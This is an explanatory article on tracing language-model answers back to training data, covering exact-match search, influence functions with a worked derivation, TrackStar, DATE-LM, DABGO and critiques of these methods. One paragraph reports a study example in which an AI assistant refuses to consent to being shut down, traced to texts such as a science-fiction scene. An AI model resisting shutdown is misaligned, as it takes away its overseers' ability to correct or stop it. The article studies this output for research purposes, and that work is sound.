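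The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and in 47.3% of those cases its first choice of document was right. When the identifiers were random numbers, the second figure fell to 39.8%. Questions about different people with the same surname led to mostly different identifiers, so the model wasn't simply matching names.

These results depended on where the identifier appeared in the training text. Placing it once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked, but this made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A compromise was to put the identifier at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, which makes every answer longer.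 The model also had to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time.

Each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, so a correct identifier always named the document the model had learned it from. Real facts often appear in many documents. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, with titles as identifiers. Putting the title at the end of each document helped the model cite text it had memorised word for word, but seldom helped it cite facts that it had to paraphrase or combine.

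To fix this, they generated extra training text that states each fact in different ways and trains the model to go both from title to fact and from fact to title. This raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. Citations were still improving when the extra text reached 16 times the length of the original documents, which would be very expensive for a corpus of trillions of tokens. Developers could limit the cost by doing this only for sources they trust, as Khalifa and colleagues suggest.

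### What an auditor can say

An exact match shows that the words are in the training data and where they occur. Longer and rarer matches are stronger evidence that the answer and the document are connected. "On 1 November 1968" probably occurs in many documents that have nothing to do with George Harrison, while a match of 50 unusual tokens is unlikely to be a coincidence. An auditor could judge what is unusual by running the same search on text that people wrote after the training data was collected. If that text has equally long matches, the model's match is not unusual.

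A passage found by searching for similar meaning needs more checking, because the search always returns the closest passages, even if none is relevant. An auditor has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. If it does, the model could have learned the fact from that passage. Gradient-based methods such as TrackStar are meant to estimate whether it did.

OLMoTrace shows only the K least probable matches, so text it doesn't highlight may still be in the training data. To check, the auditor has to search the index directly and try several forms of the text because, as Ruckdeschel and colleagues note, the index treats a word after a quotation mark differently from the same word after a space. If a complete index contains none of these forms, the auditor can say that the exact words aren't in the data. This helps check whether a developer removed a particular phone number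 or copied paragraph. The lack of an exact match doesn't show that the model made up its answer, which might paraphrase one document or combine several.

When a search by meaning finds no supporting passage, that is even weaker evidence that none exists. On plain questions, the best method in *DataDignity* left the right document out of its first ten results about 23% of the time, even though it searched only a few thousand articles and their variants.

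Without access to the training data, an auditor can only search a substitute such as the public web. A match there shows that the text existed, but not that the developer trained the model on it. A failed search shows very little, because the training data may have included private documents or pages that have since gone offline.

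## Which training documents led the model to its answer?

Text searches such as OLMoTrace can find training documents that resemble an answer, but a resemblance doesn't show that a document affected the model. To test this directly, a developer could remove the document, train the model again from the start, and check whether the answer became less probable. C4, a public collection of web text, contains 365 million passages, so testing each one would take 365 million training runs. Two runs on the same data can also produce slightly different models by chance, and that difference may hide the effect of one document. Some researchers remove many documents at once and work out each one's effect from the results, but this still takes hundreds of runs (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, *DATE-LM*, 2025).

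Most methods therefore estimate the effect from a single trained model. Many build on influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to deep learning in 2017.

### Deriving the formula

The formula needs three quantities:

- The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts a text z. It rises as the model gives the text a lower probability.
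- The gradient is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Here g_m is the gradient for a training document m, and g_q is the gradient for a query q, meaning a question together with the model's answer.
- The Hessian H is a square table that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Large entries on its diagonal mean that the loss curves steeply, so moving those weights soon makes the model worse at predicting its training data.

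Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define influence by giving one document slightly more weight in training:

1. Training finds the weights that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N documents. At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero.
2. Document m now gets an extra weight ε, so the new weights minimise J(θ) + εL(m, θ). At the new minimum, the gradient of J plus εg_m is zero.
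3. If ε is small, the weights move by a small amount Δθ, and the gradient of J changes from zero to about HΔθ. Therefore HΔθ + εg_m ≈ 0, which gives Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_m.
4. This movement changes the loss on the query by about g_qᵀΔθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of m on q:

influence = −g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_m

Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N, and adding a second copy of it corresponds to ε = 1/N. A negative influence means more weight on the document would lower the loss and make the answer more probable. Some papers reverse the sign so that supporting documents get positive scores.

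Suppose a model has only two weights, with H = diag(2, 0.5), g_q = (1, 1) and g_m = (2, −1). The inverse of H is diag(0.5, 2).

| | Movement of the weights, per unit of ε | Change in the query's loss, per unit of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Without H | −g_m = (−2, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| With H | −H⁻¹g_m = (−1, 2) | −1 + 2 = +1 |

Without H, the document appears to make the answer more probable, but when H is included, it makes the answer less probable. The loss on the rest of the training data curves steeply in the direction of the first weight, so that weight can move less than the second.

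The average loss θ₁² + 0.25θ₂² has this Hessian and a minimum at (0, 0), so we can use it to check the result. Adding ε(2θ₁ − θ₂) for the document moves the minimum to (−ε, 2ε). If the query's loss is θ₁ + θ₂ plus a constant, it rises by ε. With 1,000 training documents, a second copy of this one would raise the query's loss by 0.001.

### From two weights to billions

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Older methods avoided writing it out by repeating a calculation thousands of times, each time requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and describes each with two much smaller tables. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older methods and far faster, so they could study models with up to 52 billion weights.

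The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Training of large language models usually stops before that point, and many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well. H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

Grosse and colleagues therefore ask instead how the finished model's weights would change if the model put slightly more emphasis on document m, while a penalty kept its weights and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. In the formula, G + λI replaces H. G approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature, and λ is a positive constant that ensures G + λI has an inverse. This makes the calculation possible, but the result describes small adjustments to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, and they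 didn't test how well it predicts the outcome of a real training run without the document.

### Early findings about facts and reasoning

In one of Grosse and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about unrelated subjects, including Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The influential texts for larger models generally had a more abstract connection to the output. Influence was also spread over many texts, so typical outputs didn't seem to come from memorising a few of them.

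A text influenced the answer significantly only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. By this measure, "*Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968" could influence the answer to a question about the album's release date, while "November 1968 saw the release of *Wonderwall Music*" would have almost no influence. The two sentences support the answer equally well, so a search for supporting sources should find both.

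*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. Two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, each answered 40 questions of each kind. Scoring all the training data for one question would take about as much computation as training the model, so the researchers scored a sample of 5 million documents.

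For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The 30% may be lower because the larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened.

The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method instead. Documents with the formula or code for finding the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, whereas documents that influenced the answer to one factual question usually had little influence on answers to other factual questions.

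The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so it may have missed more influential documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the reasoning steps. They found such answers for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but outside the top 500 documents. An auditor who traces a calculation should therefore expect to find worked examples of the method that may not contain the answer.

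### How TrackStar works

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all of a model's training data instead of a sample. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on the 365 million passages of C4 and developed a method called TrackStar. For each passage and each query, a program does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
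2. It divides each number in the gradient by that number's typical size during training, so that a few weights with large gradients don't dominate.
3. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, in which each new number is a randomly weighted sum of the old ones. This roughly preserves how similar two gradients are.
4. It applies an approximate Hessian, estimated from how the gradients of many texts vary together. The estimate includes gradients from the test questions, which reduces the weight of anything the questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
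5. It scales the result to length 1. Without this step, long passages with large gradients would rank highly for almost every query.

The influence score is the sum of the products of the passage's numbers and the query's corresponding numbers. It is highest when training on the passage and training on the answer would push the model's weights in the same direction.

The researchers checked the scores with what they call a tail-patch test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged the result over the top ten passages for each query.

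### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They compared it with BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, an embedding model that matches meanings. They used an entailment model to check whether each passage stated the fact. Mean reciprocal rank is higher when the first passage that states it is nearer the top of the list.

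| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without step 4 | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar without steps 4 and 5 | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as BM25's did. BM25 therefore suits someone who wants a source to cite, while a developer who wants to change the model's behaviour has more reason to use TrackStar.

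A smaller search, over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, supports this distinction. Sentences already known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

However, the tail-patch test measures a passage's effect on a finished model, which may differ from its effect during training. If the model has already learned a fact well, training on it again changes little. In the Wikipedia search, sentences that state the fact raised the probability by 1.10% when the model had the fact wrong and by 0.32% when it had it right. A passage could therefore be the original source of an answer and still score low. TrackStar's passages had the larger effect in both cases, so this doesn't explain the whole difference.

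### Why the top passage may not mention the fact

The passages that TrackStar ranked first show several ways in which a text might help a model without stating the answer:

| Prompt and answer | Subject of the top passage | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa | A different man named Alemayehu, who writes about Ethiopia | The name suggests a country |
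| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language: Dutch | His birth in Amsterdam | The birthplace suggests a language |
| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw | Places often take a person's name |
| Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit | A podcast about games and comics | None that a reader can see |

Chang and colleagues use the term "priors" for associations like the one between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia. A model with no information about Alemayehu Shumye could still correctly answer "Addis Ababa" based on his name. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

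Some of the results are probably noise. A long passage that repeats a loosely relevant phrase can get a high score because its gradient adds up the effect of every token. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in", followed by lists of languages. Its high score may also reflect a real prior in favour of "English", and we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

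Tracing an answer marked wrong can reveal a flaw in the test. Of 1,592 such answers, 28.5% had at least one supporting passage in TrackStar's top ten, often because the question had more than one right answer. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor", but the expected answer was "comedian".

The passages TrackStar retrieved contained the fact more often for larger models and for models trained longer. Better models may rely more on texts that contain the fact and less on guesses from names. If this trend continues, searches for influence and searches for support would find more of the same documents, although their results still differed greatly for the largest model tested.

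### The cost and difficulty of a full search

TrackStar's index stores 65,536 numbers for each of the 365 million passages and takes up 87 terabytes. That is about 540 bytes per token of training text, compared with about 9 bytes for the exact-word index of OLMo 3's training data. At TrackStar's rate, an index of OLMo 3's 6 trillion tokens would take up about 3,300 terabytes. Less compression would probably improve the results for the 8-billion-weight model, but it would make the index larger.

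Later searches take less computation with the index, because a program computes each passage's gradient once and can compare it with any number of future answers. Grosse and colleagues' method has to recompute the passages' gradients for each new batch of queries because they are too large to store.

Searching all the data is also harder than most tests of these methods suggest. TRAK, a method that Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, had done well at finding the right sentences among only about 300 others. Chang and colleagues reproduced this result, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. When they gave TRAK all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the figure fell to 0.001.

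Part of the fall comes from the larger number of candidates. A method that ranks the right sentence above 99% of the others puts about three sentences ahead of it in a set of 300, and about 196,000 in a set of 19.6 million. But Chang and colleagues attribute most of the fall to two details of TRAK's design. It applies one of its corrections to a whole text instead of to each token, and it doesn't scale gradients to the same length. In a version of TrackStar, moving the correction from the token to the whole text was enough to cut the mean reciprocal rank from 0.122 to 0.001. Results from small sets of candidates are therefore weak evidence of whether a method could search a real training corpus.

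### When the right document uses different words

BM25 may do well at finding facts because the question and the source usually share names. Jiao and colleagues designed DATE-LM, a set of tests for attribution methods, to remove some of this advantage. They replaced names in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, and tested models that had trained on the altered text. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how many of the supporting passages appeared in the top 50:

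| Method | What it compares | Share of supporting passages found |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 31.3% |
| Rep-Sim | The model's internal values for each text | 62.5% |
| Grad-Sim | Gradients, scaled to the same length | 62.6% |
| LESS | Gradients, adjusted for the training algorithm | 49.1% |
| Grad-Dot | Gradients, without scaling | 22.6% |

Grad-Sim found twice as many as BM25, so matching words is not always the best way to find the source of a fact. But Rep-Sim did just as well without computing any gradients. Jiao and colleagues class Rep-Sim as a baseline because it measures how similarly the model represents two texts and does not estimate influence. Grad-Dot, the only one of the three gradient methods without scaling, did worst, much like TrackStar without step 5.

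Another DATE-LM test hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method found them. The gradient methods did reasonably well until the test included examples in which an assistant politely refuses a toxic request. These look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. For Llama 3.1 8B, LESS's score fell from 0.627 to 0.372, where 1 is perfect. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. Gradient scores can therefore depend heavily on a text's style. This also matters for tracing facts, since a passage that denies a claim may closely resemble one that asserts it.

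No method came first in all of DATE-LM's tests, and simple baselines often matched or beat methods that cost several times as much computation.

### Training on the answer instead

Because the Hessian is symmetric, the influence formula gives the same result when the document and the query are swapped. In the example with two weights, it gives +1 either way. A researcher can therefore train the model briefly on the answer and see which training documents it then predicts better or worse.

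*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called DABGO. The method trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make the answer more probable, and another for ten steps to make it less probable. It then calculates the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the size of the difference between the two losses.

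They tested the method on small models in the style of GPT-2, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on old books. Their version of the tail-patch test trains the model for one step on the top passages together and measures the percentage change in the answer's probability, whether up or down. With the top ten passages, the results were:

| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 8.8% | 50.0% |
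| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

In Berdoz and colleagues' test, TrackStar did hardly better than random passages, although it had clearly outperformed BM25 in Chang and colleagues' tests. Berdoz and colleagues ran it without the part of step 4 that adapts to the test questions, on much smaller models and with complete sentences as answers. Their test also counts a fall in probability as a success, which suits DABGO because DABGO also ignores the direction of a change. Together, the results suggest that a method's ranking depends on the model and the details of the test.

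Berdoz and colleagues also ran a real removal experiment, which is rare because retraining takes so much compute. For four answers from the model trained on books, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on the answers more than removing those chosen by any other method. This is more direct evidence than a tail-patch test, but it covers only four answers.

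DABGO would take a lot of compute for a large model. It needs no stored gradients, but it has to process the entire training set twice for every answer.

### Following the steps of training

Another group of methods uses a record of the training run instead of only the finished model. They estimate how leaving a document out of one step would have changed the weights, then follow that change through all the later steps. This avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum, but errors can enter in other ways. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, describe three sources:

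- The formula may not match how the developers trained the model.
- The formula treats each change as proportional to its cause, which is only roughly true.
- Computers round numbers, and graphics processors don't always give identical results.

Most methods assume that training moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. This assumption was the largest mismatch between formula and training, because developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight and carries over some of the movement from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW.

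To test it, they repeated training runs, each time leaving one example out of one step and changing nothing else. They then compared the true effects with the estimates, using a rank correlation that is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Size of training steps (learning rate) | Usual formula | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
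| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new formula roughly doubled the correlation in most of these cases, but the correlation was still low for Llama with larger steps. Larger steps make the assumption of proportional change less accurate, and the error grows with each later step. In experiments on small image classifiers, the estimates were nearly perfect for examples used near the end of training and worse for earlier ones. A document used at the start of a language model's long training run would therefore probably be especially hard to trace, although Deng and colleagues tested no language model larger than Llama 3.2 1B.

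### The case against influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The researchers give three reasons: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces unavoidable errors at this scale, fine-tuning may stop before the model settles at a minimum, and a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

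The first objection is partly about the approximation's accuracy, which can improve. Ruis and colleagues tested EK-FAC by removing the documents it identified as influential from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model, then retraining the model. The model's accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. The approximation was good enough to find documents that affected the model's accuracy, at least in fine-tuning.

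Grosse and colleagues' reformulation resolves the second objection because it doesn't require training to reach a minimum. But it estimates the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, while someone who asks where an answer came from usually wants to know about the whole training run.

The third objection is harder to dismiss. The formula does account for the difference between weights and outputs, because multiplying by g_q removes weight changes that don't affect the loss on the answer. But a change in loss can be too small to change what the model writes. For example, a document that raises the probability of "1 November 1968" from 60% to 62% has some influence, but a model that always picks the most probable answer would give the same date without it.

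The experiments suggest that influence scores can find groups of documents that matter more than random groups. They are much weaker evidence that a particular document caused a particular answer. When a thousand pages give the same date, each has almost no influence, and adding up their scores doesn't help because the total is still close to zero.

### What evidence each claim needs

A high influence score invites several claims about a document, and each needs its own evidence. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, set out five questions for developers who want to use attribution to choose training data:

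| Question | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated output and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | A comparison of the documents' content and wording with rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern a reader noticed |
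| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Predictions checked against new evidence | Whether changing the training data would have the expected effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and measures its side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of how the data affects the model's internal values and behaviour | Which data to choose next time |

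The same distinctions apply to a single answer. If TrackStar ranks an old fan page first for the answer "On 1 November 1968", that ranking is evidence on the first question only. The page may rank first because it contains the date, or because it repeats the album's title 40 times. Changing the date on the page and retraining a small model would help separate these explanations.

Matlin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *IF-Guide*, a 2025 study by Zachary Coalson and colleagues. The study used EK-FAC to find the training documents that most influenced toxic outputs from Pythia-160M, a small model trained on 1 billion tokens of web text. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

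The document scores had combined common words such as "the", odd tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the influence on non-toxic outputs and looked for places where several high-scoring tokens were close together, which selected about 2% of the tokens. When they trained models of up to 1 billion weights with a penalty on those tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, and fluency stayed within the normal range.

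The experiment answers the fourth question for this collection of text, because it changed the training and measured the result. It doesn't show that the same rule would work on other text, since the larger models used the tokens selected with the small one. Matlin and colleagues add that a simple classifier for toxic words might do as well with less computation. That comparison would have to include the computation needed to run EK-FAC.
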